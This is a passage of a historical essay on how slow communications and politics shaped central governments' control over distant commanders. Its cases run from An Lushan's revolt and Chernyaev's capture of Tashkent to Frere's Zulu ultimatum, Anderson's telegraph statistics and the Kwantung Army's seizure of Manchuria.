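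An's base depended less on the capital than other commands did. According to Pulleyblank, grain and cloth reached Fanyang from the south by canal and sea without passing through Chang'an, so the soldiers received them from An and not from the emperor. Pulleyblank also describes old resentments in Hebei, the north-eastern plain. Khitan horsemen from beyond the frontier overran it in the 690s, and the imperial commander then punished the towns that had submitted to them.

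Emperor Xuanzong had few good troops of his own. The court had recruited 120,000 new guards for Chang'an in 723, but within a few years most of the guard regiments existed only on paper. About half a century after the revolt, a writer described the guards as market traders who dealt in silk if they were rich, played tug-of-war if they were strong, and trembled in an emergency. This is a caricature, but in 752 four hundred men under a palace eunuch were enough to defeat an attempted coup, which does not suggest a large or formidable garrison. Nobody knows how many guards could still fight in 755.

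Rivalry at court turned An's strength into a danger. When Li Linfu died, Yang Guozhong, a cousin of the emperor's favourite consort, Yang Guifei, became chief minister. He and An competed for influence over Xuanzong, who was seventy, and Yang kept telling the emperor that An was about to rebel. The warnings probably helped cause the rebellion, because An had to expect that Yang would destroy him as soon as the emperor died. When An marched, he claimed to have secret orders to remove Yang. He presented his revolt as service to the throne, as Severus had when he set out to avenge Pertinax.

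### Thirty-three days to Luoyang

Fanyang was about 900 kilometres from Chang'an in a straight line, and well over 1,000 by the road through Luoyang, the eastern capital. Yue Sitong (2026), in *灵武即位与安史之乱中西北军镇地位的嬗变*, an article on the north-western armies in the war, finds that Xuanzong became certain of the revolt in the middle ten days of the eleventh lunar month. Those days ran from 18 to 27 December, by the dates in *安祿山*, the Chinese Text Project's entry on An. The traditional date is 22 December, six days after An set out, so relay riders must have covered at least 150 kilometres a day, about twice the normal pace of the Roman post. The first reports may have arrived even sooner, because the traditional account says that Xuanzong dismissed them as slander by An's enemies.

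| Date | Event | Days since An marched |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December 755 | An leaves Fanyang | 0 |
| 22 December | Xuanzong accepts that An has rebelled | 6 |
| 13 January 756 | The court orders nearly all its western troops to arrive by the 26th | 28 |
| 18 January | Luoyang falls | 33 |
| 24 or 27 January | Xuanzong has the two defeated generals executed | 39 or 42 |
| 5 February | An proclaims himself emperor in Luoyang | 51 |
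| 7 July | The rebels destroy the army from Tong Pass | 204 |
| Mid-July | Xuanzong flees, and the rebels take Chang'an | about 210 |

At that speed a report and its answer took about twelve days, so the court had time to respond before An reached Luoyang. It sent General Feng Changqing to raise recruits in the city, and General Gao Xianzhi followed with guards and more recruits. It also summoned troops from the western armies that faced Tibet and the steppe. On 13 January, before those troops had arrived, it summoned the rest of the western armies except the garrisons of forts and towns. But the headquarters of Hexi, one of the western commands, was nearly 700 kilometres beyond Chang'an. Yue thinks the main body of the western troops was only just arriving when Feng and Gao died.

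If Xuanzong had heard of the revolt on the day it began and acted at once, the deadline could have been 20 January instead of 26 January, two days too late to save Luoyang. Instant delivery of orders to the west might have saved a few more days. The court may therefore have lost the city because of delay, but delay does not explain why An had so many soldiers or why only recruits opposed him.

### The order to leave Tong Pass

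Tong Pass lies between the mountains and the Yellow River, about 125 kilometres east of Chang'an. Gao and Feng retreated there after losing Luoyang, and the rebels could not get through. The retreat was probably the best decision anyone on the Tang side made that winter. But Bian Lingcheng, a eunuch attached to the army, denounced the two generals, and Xuanzong had them executed.

Geshu Han, the governor of Hexi and its neighbour Longyou, took over although he was seriously ill. Old histories put his force at 200,000 men, including the western troops and what was left of Gao's army. He held the pass for more than five months, and time seemed to favour the court. Meanwhile, a stubborn defence at Yongqiu, east of Luoyang, blocked the rebels' way south, and another loyal general, Guo Ziyi, led the main army of Shuofang, a northern command, into Hebei behind them.

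Yang Guozhong was afraid that Geshu would turn his army against him. According to the traditional account, one of Geshu's officers had urged him to do so. The court also heard that the rebel force in front of the pass was small and weak. Geshu replied that it was bait and asked to stay where he was, but Xuanzong sent messenger after messenger ordering him to attack. He finally marched out, and on 7 July the rebels trapped his army in a narrow defile. One of his officers handed him over to An. Xuanzong is supposed to have realised that the pass was lost when its nightly all-clear beacon did not appear.

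Emperor Xuanzong could reach Geshu in about a day, and Geshu obeyed him. But Xuanzong knew less about the enemy than Geshu did, and he could not tell what Geshu intended. From the palace, a loyal commander waiting for a better moment looks just like a disloyal one saving his army for himself, and after An's revolt it was reasonable to worry about disloyalty. Fast couriers let Xuanzong question Geshu as often as he liked, but they could not make the answers more believable. They also let him overrule Geshu, who was at the pass and better informed.

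A Spanish viceroy could have acknowledged such an order, suspended it and written home to explain why. Geshu protested, but he had no accepted right to keep refusing, and he had taken over from two men who were executed for using their own judgement. If the court had been a month away, he might have held the pass because each order to attack would have been out of date when it arrived.

It is less certain that holding the pass would have won the war. Yue describes troops from the same western commands losing again near Chang'an in early 757. But by then they were the survivors of a disaster, so their defeat is weak evidence of how they would have fought from behind the walls of Tong Pass.

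### Two emperors at once

Delay mattered more after Chang'an fell, because the court split. Xuanzong fled towards Sichuan, in the south-west. On the way, his guards killed Yang Guozhong and forced the emperor to have Yang Guifei strangled. Xuanzong's heir went north to Lingwu, the headquarters of Shuofang, and took the throne there on 12 August without waiting for his father's permission. Three days later, Xuanzong issued an edict that put his son in charge of the northern armies, evidently unaware that his son was now emperor.

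For some weeks a distant governor could not be sure which emperor to obey. In the far west, the commanders of Anxi received the new emperor's call for help and planned to send troops slowly while they waited to see how things turned out, until a colleague shamed them into going. Yue infers from family epitaphs that the governor of Hexi, whom Xuanzong had appointed, also kept his distance from the new emperor, Xuanzong's son, until Xuanzong formally gave up the throne. Officials in Spanish America faced a similar problem in 1808.

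The Tang retook both capitals in late 757 with the help of Uighur cavalry from the steppe. The rebels could not trust one another either. An's son had him murdered in January 757, one of An's generals later killed the son, and that general's son then killed him.

### Foreign generals or careless rules

Pulleyblank later argued that the frontier army had become "barbarized" and cut off from Chinese civilians, and that the appointment of non-Chinese governors in 747 did more than anything else to prepare the revolt. Skaff disputes this with evidence from excavated tombs and funerary epitaphs. Soldiers of many origins served on both sides, and the non-Chinese among them had adopted Chinese culture to very different degrees. He instead blames institutional failures by the court, which combined commands, ignored its own time limits and stopped inspecting.

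Skaff's case against the cultural explanation is strong. Geshu Han was partly Türgesh, from a Turkic people further west, and Gao Xianzhi was of Korean descent. But the decision of 747 could still have mattered for a reason other than culture, because it replaced men who wanted to be ministers with others who were barred from the role. Ko and colleagues link the war to the steppe through An's nomadic origins, but the connection seems weak because he made his career in the Tang army.

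In his early work, Pulleyblank put more weight on Hebei. He thought that An gave its people a focus for a separate identity that had existed long before An himself. He rejected another historian's suggestion that the region's great families led the opposition to the Tang, since he found no sign that they had acted as a party against it. Hebei stayed largely outside the court's control long after An's death, which gives Pulleyblank's general idea some support.

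### The governors of the north-east

The court ended the war partly by leaving several surrendered rebel generals in charge of Hebei. These governors kept the taxes they collected and appointed their own officials. When one died, a son or an officer the troops preferred usually took over and then asked the emperor to confirm him. One family governed the province of Chengde from 821 to 921 and outlasted the dynasty by fourteen years. In practice this was close to secession, but for most of the period the governors acknowledged the emperor and used the titles he gave them.

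The distance from Hebei to Chang'an had not changed since the 730s, when the court could recall a governor there by letter, but by the 780s removing one required an army that the court could barely afford. In 781 the emperor Dezong refused to let the governor of Chengde's son succeed him, and a wider war followed. By 783 a single campaign, against a governor south of the Yellow River, was costing more than 1.3 million strings of coins a month. Troops on their way to that front received a smaller silk bonus than they had expected, and they drove Dezong out of Chang'an. His grandson Xianzong had made even the Hebei governors submit by 819, but they broke away again within three years.

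The governors had trouble with their own agents, and distance played no part in it. One modern historian has counted ninety-nine mutinies in the provincial armies of the late Tang, most often over money. At Xuzhou, south of Hebei, the elite guards expected a banquet every day, and one governor drank with them, patted them on the back and sang to them. A title from the emperor probably helped such a governor, since it was something his ambitious officers lacked.

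During the war, the number of military provinces grew from ten to more than forty. Most were run by loyal governors, who could be almost as troublesome as the former rebels. To have some force of its own, the court built up the palace armies and put eunuchs in command because they seemed the safest to trust. In time, the eunuchs used those armies to control the emperors.

### The Song choice

The Song dynasty began in 960, when soldiers hailed their general, Zhao Kuangyin, as emperor. To keep anyone from overthrowing him in the same way, he persuaded the leading generals to retire on generous terms, gathered the best troops around his capital, rotated officers between units, and gave civil officials control of provincial government and revenue. The dynasty lasted until 1279, and no Song general took the throne. In terms of Zheng's model, the Song delegated very little military power and accepted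 a weaker frontier to make the government safer.

The second Song emperor, Taizong, even gave his generals diagrams showing how to arrange their armies. In 979, at Mancheng in Hebei, commanders facing a Khitan invasion saw that his diagram would scatter their men in eight separate formations. After one of them offered to take the blame for disobeying, they arranged the army their own way and won. Geshu Han had faced much the same choice at Tong Pass, but he obeyed his orders.

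Historians disagree about how much this distrust weakened the Song. The dynasty paid the Khitan state of Liao every year from 1005 to keep the peace. It held the region around modern Beijing only from 1123 to 1125, and in 1127 it lost all of northern China to the Jurchens, another people from the north-east. It also executed Yue Fei, its most successful general, while negotiating with them. But an earlier dynasty had given away the main northern passes in 938, before the Song existed. The Song also lacked most of the western pastures where the Tang had kept 325,700 horses in 754, and Ko and colleagues explain that steppe-bred horses gave northern armies a lasting advantage. These disadvantages probably explain more of the Song's weakness than its treatment of generals does, since bolder commanders would have faced the same open border and shortage of cavalry. The payments to Liao also cost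 far less than a war and secured more than a century of peace.

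## Tashkent in 1865 and Zululand in 1879: wars begun without the capital's consent

By the 1860s a minister could telegraph an order across Europe in minutes, but the lines stopped well short of most frontiers. Russian telegrams for Central Asia went as far as Orenburg or Omsk, on the northern edge of the steppe, and British telegrams for South Africa went as far as Madeira. Riders or steamers carried them the rest of the way. Major General Mikhail Chernyaev in Central Asia and Sir Bartle Frere in South Africa both started wars before their governments could stop them.

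### Chernyaev at Chimkent and Tashkent

In the early 1860s Russia had two lines of forts running south into the steppe, with more than 1,000 kilometres between their far ends. In December 1863 Tsar Alexander II ordered the army to join them. The khanate of Kokand lay south of the gap, and its largest city, Tashkent, had at least 100,000 people. The foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, wanted to stay out of the city. The war minister, Dmitry Miliutin, was more willing to advance, but not yet.

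Chernyaev, a quarrelsome veteran of the Crimean War, commanded the eastern force. According to *Inadvertent Expansion*, the journey from Orenburg to the front took a month, so St Petersburg waited at least two months for a reply. Chernyaev already had reason to expect forgiveness for disobeying orders. In 1863 his superiors had told him to be as peaceable as possible on a reconnaissance, but he bombarded the town of Suzaq after someone there fired on him. The town surrendered, and Gorchakov praised the result.

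The dates below follow the Julian calendar that Russia used, which was twelve days behind the Western one.

| Date | On the frontier | At headquarters and in St Petersburg |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June 1864 | Chernyaev takes Aulie-Ata, his goal for the year | |
| 21 September | He takes Chimkent, 160 km further on | |
| 2 October | His first assault on Tashkent fails, with 16 dead and 62 wounded | |
| 31 October | | Gorchakov writes that Russia will occupy no more land |
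| Early November | | Omsk learns of the failed assault from private letters |
| 21 November | | Gorchakov assures the European powers that the advance is over |
| 2 December | | The tsar hears of the failed assault |
| 2 February 1865 | | Miliutin orders Chernyaev to do nothing without orders and reinforcements |
| 25 February | | Orenburg tells him to help Tashkent become a Russian vassal |
| 23 April | He answers Orenburg's letter, and marches within a week | |
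| 2 May | He reports that he is advancing without waiting for reinforcements | |
| 11 June | He reports that he has decided to storm the city | |
| 15–17 June | He storms Tashkent, and it surrenders | |
| 23–29 July | | Gorchakov and Miliutin rule out a retreat |
| August 1866 | | Russia annexes Tashkent |

If the letter of 2 May reached Orenburg in a month and the telegraph carried it the same day, an immediate order to stop would have reached Chernyaev at the start of July, two weeks after the city surrendered. The ministers had no chance to stop him after his letter of 11 June, because he attacked four days later.

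When Miliutin heard that Chernyaev had first moved against Chimkent, he complained that "communications are so slow that any instructions arrive too late." The next day he wired Omsk anyway to order that Chernyaev go no further than planned. After Chimkent fell, Miliutin asked who would guarantee that Chernyaev would not find it necessary to take Tashkent next, and then Kokand. The tsar called the capture of Chimkent "a glorious affair" and gave Chernyaev the St George's Cross.

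### What Chernyaev told his superiors

Chernyaev justified each advance by a threat that nobody in St Petersburg could check. He said he had to take Chimkent because Kokand was massing troops there, and both times he marched on Tashkent, he cited the plans of the emir of Bukhara, Kokand's neighbour. Some of these threats were real. Kokand did have a large force at Chimkent, and Bukharan soldiers slipped into Tashkent during the siege.

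Chernyaev was slower to report bad news. His reports of 11, 13 and 17 October did not mention the failed assault to his superior at Omsk, Alexander Duhamel, who learned of it only when private letters reached the Siberian town of Semipalatinsk. Duhamel wrote to Chernyaev that St Petersburg might hear of the assault first through Orenburg, and that Miliutin might then think Duhamel was hiding it. Chernyaev replied that he had reported the assault on 11 October. Historians still disagree about whether he delayed on purpose. Duhamel's worry shows that an officer's silence could also harm the governor above him, who had to answer for events he had not heard about.

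The ministers also depended on their officers for basic geography. *Russia, Khoqand, and the Search for a “Natural” Frontier, 1863–1865* (Morrison 2014) traces how the ministers planned a border along the river Arys with Chimkent as one of its points. Gorchakov later admitted that they had chosen Chimkent because they thought it was on the Russian side of the river. It was on the other side, so no officer could both hold the town and stop at the river. In November 1864 Miliutin concluded that nobody could fix the border between Chimkent and Tashkent from the capital, and proposed leaving the decision to Chernyaev, the man keenest to move the frontier.

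### How far he disobeyed

*Inadvertent Expansion* treats the conquests of Chimkent and Tashkent as Chernyaev's own decisions, the first going beyond his orders and the second against them. Morrison argues that Chernyaev decided when Russia advanced but not where. Miliutin's plan of January 1864 already included moving the border to Chimkent at some later date. Chernyaev's instructions in the letter of 25 February 1865 were to help turn Tashkent into a state independent of Kokand, and it is hard to see how he could have done that while Kokand had a garrison there.

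Morrison's *‘Nechto Eroticheskoe’, 'Courir après l'ombre'?* (2014) goes further and calls the final assault at least tacitly authorised. Officials at Orenburg had wanted Tashkent since the late 1850s, mainly because garrisons in the bare steppe were expensive to feed. The article also points out that a steppe expedition needed thousands of camels and so normally required St Petersburg's approval in advance.

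The argument about camels is weaker for the last step, since Tashkent was only 120 kilometres from Chimkent and Chernyaev set out with 1,300 men. Miliutin had told him to wait for reinforcements, and Chernyaev admitted in a letter of 2 May that he did not. Several accounts suggest that he hurried because the new governor at Orenburg, Nikolai Kryzhanovskii, planned to visit that summer and might share the credit. The ministers had also asked for a vassal state, not a Russian city. The attack was therefore unauthorised, but it was less of a break with the government than the legend of a rogue general suggests, because the government had been arguing for years about whether to do much the same thing.

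Morrison cites the historian Svetlana Gorshenina's suggestion that the legend of an uncontrollable "man on the spot" also let Russian statesmen avoid responsibility for conquests they were glad to keep.

### Frere's ultimatum to the Zulu king

British ministers had less to gain from a war in Zululand, an independent kingdom on the border of the colony of Natal. In the autumn of 1878 they were already heading for war in Afghanistan and did not want a second one. Frere, the high commissioner for South Africa, hoped to unite the region's colonies under British rule, and he thought the army of the Zulu king, Cetshwayo, threatened them all.

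The Zulus also had an old land dispute with the Boers, the Dutch-speaking settlers of the Transvaal, which Britain had annexed in 1877. Cetshwayo agreed to arbitration, and in June 1878 the commissioners found largely in his favour. Frere withheld their decision until December, when he attached conditions that amounted to an ultimatum. Cetshwayo had to disband his army, accept a British official at his court, hand over men accused of border offences and let missionaries return. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Lord Lansdowne, who opened the attack on Frere's policy in the House of Lords, said that Frere's own colleagues had warned him the Zulus would refuse.

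| Date | In South Africa | In London |
|---|---|---|
| September 1878 | Frere asks for more troops | Ministers later refuse |
| 5 November | Frere sends a telegram | |
| 21 November | | Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the colonial secretary, agrees to send troops, but only for defence |
| 23 November | | Frere's telegram of 5 November arrives |
| 10 December | Frere acknowledges the earlier refusal and says he will do his best without the troops | |
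| 11 December | Cetshwayo's envoys receive the ultimatum | |
| 16 December | | Hicks Beach tells the Commons that he hopes for peace |
| 11 January 1879 | Lord Chelmsford's army invades | |
| 22 January | A Zulu army destroys the British camp at Isandlwana, killing about 1,300 | |
| 24 January | Frere writes to explain why he did not wait for London's consent | |
| 11 February | | News of Isandlwana arrives |
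| 19 March | | Hicks Beach censures Frere but leaves him in office |

The Zulus received the ultimatum on 11 December. On 16 December, when Reuters had just reported an ultimatum, Hicks Beach told the Commons that the report must refer to a message in Frere's latest telegram, dated 19 November, according to Hansard. That message asked Cetshwayo to send people to hear the boundary decision, and Hicks Beach thought it might well lead to a settlement.

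### Whether a cable would have stopped him

South Africa had no cable to Europe until the end of 1879. Frere's telegram of 5 November took eighteen days to reach London, most of them on a steamer, so an exchange took at least 36 days. Cetshwayo had thirty days to meet the main terms of Frere's ultimatum. If Frere had sent the text to London on the day his officials delivered it to the Zulu, an immediate veto would have reached him around 16 January, five days after the invasion. Replies also had to catch a ship at Madeira. According to Hansard, Hicks Beach later explained that he had not wired an answer to the November telegram partly because it would have arrived too late for the outgoing mail.

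Shortly before the war, Hicks Beach wrote of Frere to the prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph." *Inadvertent Expansion* uses the remark to illustrate the problem of slow messages. But Hicks Beach added in the same letter that he did not know whether he could control Frere even with a telegraph.

His critics thought he had had plenty of time. According to Hansard, Sir Charles Dilke, who led the attack in the Commons, said ministers had known since early September that Frere had completed his arrangements for an offensive war. That was about fourteen weeks before the ultimatum, long enough for two full exchanges of messages. By mid-November The Spectator was reporting that people in Natal evidently expected war. Lansdowne complained that Frere's alarming dispatches had received almost no comment throughout the spring and summer, and that he could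 find nothing to suggest the government had a policy of its own.

Dilke and Lansdowne were opposition politicians who wanted to embarrass the government, but they took their dates from papers the government had published. Dilke also accused Frere of selective reporting, saying he had told London that the Transvaal's government wanted war but not that the government of Natal, which bordered Zululand, wanted peace.

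The ministers did refuse Frere's first request for troops, and the dispatch of 21 November, which allowed troops only for defence, had seven weeks to reach him before the invasion. Frere went ahead without any sign of approval, so most of the responsibility is his. But the missing cable explains only why London could not veto the ultimatum once Frere had issued it, not why he had received no flat prohibition by October. The excuse was true but incomplete, and it was convenient because ministers who could not control Frere did not have to choose between backing his policy and replacing him. They publicly censured him only after Isandlwana.

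### Why capitals kept what their officers took

Once an officer had taken a province, ministers who gave it up could save only the cost of governing it. *Inadvertent Expansion* distinguishes this from the cost of acquiring the territory, which the officer has usually already incurred.

Suppose a province is worth 8 million roubles to the government and would cost 10 million to conquer and 6 million to hold. A minister asked beforehand would refuse to spend 16 million to gain 8 million. If an officer has already spent the 10 million, the minister keeps the province, because it is worth 8 million and holding it costs 6 million. If a retreat would also do 5 million roubles' worth of damage to the country's prestige, he should keep even a province worth 2 million, since holding it loses 4 million and leaving loses 5 million.

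These figures are invented, but the ministers in St Petersburg reasoned in much this way. After Tashkent fell, Gorchakov and Miliutin still thought the city should be independent. Then the emir of Bukhara demanded that the Russians leave, and in late July Gorchakov wrote, "We cannot retreat now." Miliutin agreed that the empire's dignity ruled out a retreat. Staying also carried little danger, because Britain had declined Kokand's appeals for help and accepted Russia's assurances.

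Defeat in Zululand committed the government to Frere's war as firmly as a victory might have. Even Lansdowne's motion of censure opened with a promise to support whatever was necessary to defend the Queen's possessions in South Africa, and he said in his speech that the disaster had to be repaired. New Zealand's Post reported that the Commons rejected Dilke's similar motion by 306 votes to 246. Large reinforcements sailed, and Chelmsford beat the Zulus at Ulundi in July. Britain then exiled Cetshwayo and broke up his kingdom, but did not annex it until 1887. Miliutin had drawn a similar lesson from the failed assault on Tashkent. He thought the failure especially harmful because Russia's small forces in Asia depended on their reputation, which made another victory more desirable.

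Each time the capital accepted an unauthorized conquest, it also made the moral hazard worse. As he moved from Suzaq to Chimkent to Tashkent, Chernyaev learned that success earned forgiveness. The tsar ordered his recall in November 1865, but for continued defiance and mismanaged finances after the conquest of Tashkent. The tsar embraced him on his return, and the War Ministry soon blamed Bukhara for the whole affair in its accounts. Chernyaev's successor used similar arguments to justify taking Khujand in 1866.

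In November 1884 the German adventurer Carl Peters reached Zanzibar and found a cable from Berlin warning him that he could expect no protection for any land he claimed. He went to the mainland anyway and collected treaties from local chiefs. Bismarck accepted the claims the following February, and Peters got to run the new colony. In 1889 he set out to claim more land, in what are now Kenya and Uganda, despite his government's efforts to hinder him. This time, as *Inadvertent Expansion* describes, Berlin refused the territory to avoid a quarrel with Britain.

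Such men were ambitious to begin with, so it is hard to tell how much they learned from precedent. Governments may also have accepted unauthorized conquests less often than it appears. *Inadvertent Expansion* acknowledges that historians are less likely to record a conquest that a government disowned than one that changed borders.

### Ili, which Russia gave back

Russia did return one large unauthorised conquest, the Ili valley in the far west of China, though it took more than ten years. Konstantin von Kaufman became governor-general at Tashkent in 1867, after assuring the tsar that he did not fear supervision. In 1870 he proposed occupying the valley, where a Muslim rebellion had driven out the Chinese authorities, but the government in St Petersburg refused. In February 1871 Kaufman acknowledged to Miliutin that he was under a "categorical order" not to take Chinese territory, but in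 May he ordered an invasion. By early July his general had 1,850 men in the valley and had declared it Russian "in perpetuity."

The news took about three weeks to reach St Petersburg. The ministers did not want to quarrel with China, so they promised to return the valley once China had regained control of the surrounding region. China did so by early 1878, probably sooner than the ministers had expected. Russia then demanded more in return for the valley. In 1879 a Chinese envoy signed a treaty that gave Russia the valley's most strategic land and five million roubles. His government rejected the treaty, sentenced him to death and prepared for war.

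The Russians worried about their honour as much as they had over Tashkent. Miliutin argued in 1879 that "the Asiatics" would mistake generosity for weakness. But Russia had only about 5,000 soldiers near Ili, and its officials believed China might have as many as 180,000 in the west. A war with Turkey had just drained the treasury. By October 1880 Miliutin wanted to avoid war with China by any means, and in February 1881 Russia agreed to return nearly all of the Ili valley for nine million roubles.

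*Inadvertent Expansion* uses the contrast with Tashkent to argue that the risk of a serious war usually decides whether a capital keeps such a gain. The comparison is good because the same tsar and war minister faced both decisions. Kaufman had disobeyed more plainly than Chernyaev, but he remained governor-general until he died in May 1882, and the government chose Chernyaev to replace him.

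## What the telegraph changed

When the Eastern Telegraph Company finished its cable from Suez to Bombay in 1870, a message between London and India took six hours. Under sail it had taken four to six months. The telegraph shortened the delay without changing the distance, so it is the closest thing in this history to an experiment on delay alone. If slow messages were the main reason distant officials disobeyed, disobedience should have fallen sharply wherever the telegraph reached.

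Headrick (2010), in *A Double-Edged Sword*, gives the times for each stage.

| Date | How a message travelled between Britain and India | One-way time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1830s | Sailing ship around Africa | 4–6 months |
| 1830 | First steamer from Bombay to Suez, then on to London | 59 days |
| 1857 | News of the Indian Rebellion | 40 days |
| From 1865 | Telegraph through the Ottoman Empire | Just over 6 days on average |
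| 1870 | Submarine cable | 6 hours |
| About 1900 | Submarine cable | 1–2 hours |

The change was less clear-cut than the table makes it look. Steamers had already cut the delay from months to weeks before anyone could telegraph India, and the first lines worked badly. The British government signed a fifty-year contract for a Red Sea cable that broke before carrying a message. On the land routes, few operators knew English and they often garbled the text, and sending twenty words cost almost three pounds. Ministries, armies and newspapers also changed in the same decades. Researchers have still used the telegraph as a test, including Hill in a study of how the Colonial Office controlled its governors.

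### Anderson's count of conquests

For *Inadvertent Expansion*, Anderson listed 258 occasions between 1816 and 2014 on which a great power took foreign territory by force or pressure, meaning to keep it. He classed a seizure as intentional if the head of government or a responsible minister had approved it in advance, and as unauthorised if a primary source, or at least two secondary ones, indicated that nobody in the capital had approved it. He could classify 251 of the seizures, and 55 of those (22 per cent) were unauthorised.

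He also recorded whether the territory had a telegraph station linked to the global network when the great power took it. The counts below follow from his figures.

| | Unauthorised | Authorised | Share unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph station in the territory | 10 | 121 | 8% |
| No station | 45 | 75 | 38% |

Places with a station differed from places without one in other ways that might explain the gap. Anderson therefore used a linear probability model, which estimates by how many percentage points each factor raises or lowers the chance that a conquest was unauthorised when the other factors stay the same. He included the year, the distance from the capital, whether the conquest belonged to a wider war, whether it risked trouble with another strong state, and whether it was an armed conquest or a political annexation. He also included the great power's relative strength, its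 form of government and how well its institutions gathered information.

Controlling for all of these reduced the gap from 30 percentage points to 23. The margin of error is wide, from about 9 points to about 38, but even 9 points is a substantial effect. The only other factor that clearly mattered was the risk of trouble with another strong state, which lowered the chance by 14 points.

Unauthorised conquests were further from the capital on average than authorised ones, at 7,040 kilometres against 5,519, but distance had no detectable effect once the model accounted for the telegraph and the other variables. This fits the Roman evidence, where the most distant legions were not the most rebellious. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect, though. An extra 5,000 kilometres could have raised or lowered the chance that a conquest was unauthorised by roughly ten percentage points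 without showing up in the results.

### How far to trust the gap

Anderson's list contains only successful conquests, because seizures that a capital quickly disowned often left little trace in the records. He thinks it plausible that unauthorised attempts failed more often than authorised ones, because officers lacked the resources or ministers rejected the result. If so, the unauthorised share of all attempts was higher than 22 per cent.

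The missing failures affect the telegraph comparison too. If ministers used the telegraph to cancel seizures that officers had already begun, those cases are missing from the group with stations. Suppose there were twenty of them, and no missing cases of any other kind. Officers would then have been less obedient than they appear, acting without orders in 30 of 151 attempts where there was a station, or 20 per cent rather than 8. The telegraph would still have helped, but much of its effect would have come from stopping seizures after they had started.

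The share of conquests that officers made without orders falls whenever ministers order more conquests, even if officers are just as likely to disobey. Ministers ordered many during the late nineteenth-century rush for colonies and the two world wars, when telegraph stations were common.

Stations were not placed at random either. If a territory had one before the conquest, a local government, a company or a rival empire had usually put it there. Such places probably had more merchants, consuls and reporters who could write home about an officer's actions, and ministers had more reason to make plans for them. Some of the 23 points may be due to these witnesses rather than the speed of the wire. The measure is also rough because it covers the territory the officer took, not the place where he received his orders. An officer with a telegraph office next to his headquarters could march into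 a country that had none.

The hardest problem is separating the telegraph's effect from other changes over the same period. Half of the unauthorised conquests had happened by 1874 and half of the authorised ones by 1896, and the telegraph spread over the same years. The model allows for a steady trend over time, but not for sudden changes such as the rush for Africa. The result for the telegraph held when Anderson allowed for each great power in turn, and then for each region. A stricter test would compare places with and without a station in the same few years, but splitting 55 unauthorised cases that finely would leave very few in each group.

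Most of the ten unauthorised conquests with a telegraph connection are unusual counterexamples. The notes to *Inadvertent Expansion* show that six happened during the First World War, when British, French and Japanese forces took German colonies in Africa and the Pacific. The telegraph stations there were in German hands and would have done little to help London restrain a British officer. The other four are western Malaya in 1874, North Borneo in 1888, eastern Morocco in 1904 and Manchuria in 1931–32.

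Where there was no telegraph station, the capital had authorised 75 conquests, or five in every eight, which weakens the case for blaming disobedience on delay. If Anderson's estimate is even roughly right, slow messages made unauthorised conquest much more common, but most of the time officers still waited for permission or acted on orders they already had.

Fast messages did not end the problem. Soldiers may have acted without orders from their civilian superiors in about one in five attempts at conquest since 1950, according to data by Dan Altman and Melissa Lee cited in the conclusion of *Inadvertent Expansion*. The data include failed attempts. In April 1983, for example, Nigerian troops under General Muhammadu Buhari seized several islands in Lake Chad against the president's orders. The one-in-five figure is close to Anderson's 22 per cent, but the two are not comparable. The recent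 cases come mostly from smaller states, where civilians often had weak control over the army.

### Manchuria, 1931–32

An officer could always ignore a telegram. *Inadvertent Expansion* quotes Thomas Robert Bugeaud, who commanded French troops in Algeria, as advising that a general facing the enemy "should burn instructions so as to avoid the temptation of reading them."

Officers of Japan's Kwantung Army read their telegrams from Tokyo and carried on with the conquest of Manchuria, in north-eastern China. The army had only 10,400 men, who guarded a small leased territory and a railway there. In 1929 two of its staff officers, Ishiwara Kanji and Itagaki Seishiro, began planning to conquer the whole region, which had 30 million people. The cabinet in Tokyo, under Prime Minister Wakatsuki Reijiro, wanted to leave the borders alone and settle disputes with China by negotiation.

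The telegraph gave Tokyo two weeks' warning. *Inadvertent Expansion* recounts that the Foreign Ministry received a telegram about a plot among young officers on 4 September 1931. On the 15th the consul general at Mukden, the main city, wired that the army was assembling troops and bringing out munitions. The War Ministry sent a general, Tatekawa Yoshitsugu, to stop any plot in person, but he took three days to get there. An accomplice at army headquarters cabled the plotters, "Plot discovered," and advised them to strike first. They brought the attack forward from 27 September to the evening of the 18th. When Tatekawa arrived that day, Itagaki had him taken to a restaurant, where he eventually passed out.

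At 10.20 that night a bomb went off on the railway. A Japanese lieutenant had planted it, but the army blamed Chinese soldiers and attacked their barracks. The cabinet met at eight the next morning and decided to contain the fighting, but the war minister did not pass on the order until six that evening. By then the army had held Mukden for five hours and the railway's northern terminus, Changchun, for three.

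Events moved faster than the telegraph on the first day, but the rest of the conquest took another twenty weeks, enough time for well over a hundred exchanges of messages. By 21 September, two days after the order, the army had also occupied Kirin, about 100 kilometres from the railway. On the 23rd the cabinet told the army to stay out of northern Manchuria, but in mid-November the army took Tsitsihar, in the north. The last big city, Harbin, fell on 5 February 1932. The Kwantung Army received its answer within a day and disobeyed it, whereas Nevelskoi was months away from any answer when he annexed land just across the Amur from Manchuria.

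The orders had some effect. In September the army tried to use staged unrest as an excuse to occupy Harbin, and the cabinet's refusal kept it out of the city for more than four months. But the cabinet could not force the army to obey. The day after the attack, Wakatsuki told a court secretary, "I am quite powerless to restrain the military." Under the constitution of 1889 the army answered to the emperor, and by tradition its field officers planned and ran their own operations. The army also had to approve the war minister, whose resignation could bring down the cabinet.

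He also had little reliable news. The army supplied most of the information from Manchuria. The consulates had few staff and often relied on army sources, and the railway's managers sympathised with the officers. Faster messages only brought the army's version of events to Tokyo sooner.

The cabinet was also frightened. An ultranationalist had shot the previous prime minister in November 1930, and the plotters of a failed coup in October 1931 had intended to kill Wakatsuki and his foreign minister. Newspapers and voters were enthusiastic about the conquest. Ministers had expected Soviet intervention or economic sanctions, and when neither came, they lost their best argument for withdrawing. Wakatsuki's cabinet fell in December, and the army set up a puppet state on 1 March 1932.

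His successor, Inukai Tsuyoshi, took a harder line on Manchuria but still wanted an obedient army. He wrote in February that officers might get used to acting together on their own beliefs and having their superiors approve afterwards. Young officers killed him in May. Ishiwara received a medal and early promotion, and Itagaki later became war minister.

Anderson blames the relations between soldiers and civilians for the loss of control, and it is hard to see what else could explain it. He draws the same conclusion about Fiume, an Adriatic port 120 kilometres from Italy's pre-war border. The writer Gabriele D'Annunzio seized it in 1919 with help from much of the Italian army and against direct orders from Rome. The Italian government gave up the city because its wartime allies refused to accept the conquest.

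### What the governors of Ceylon telegraphed

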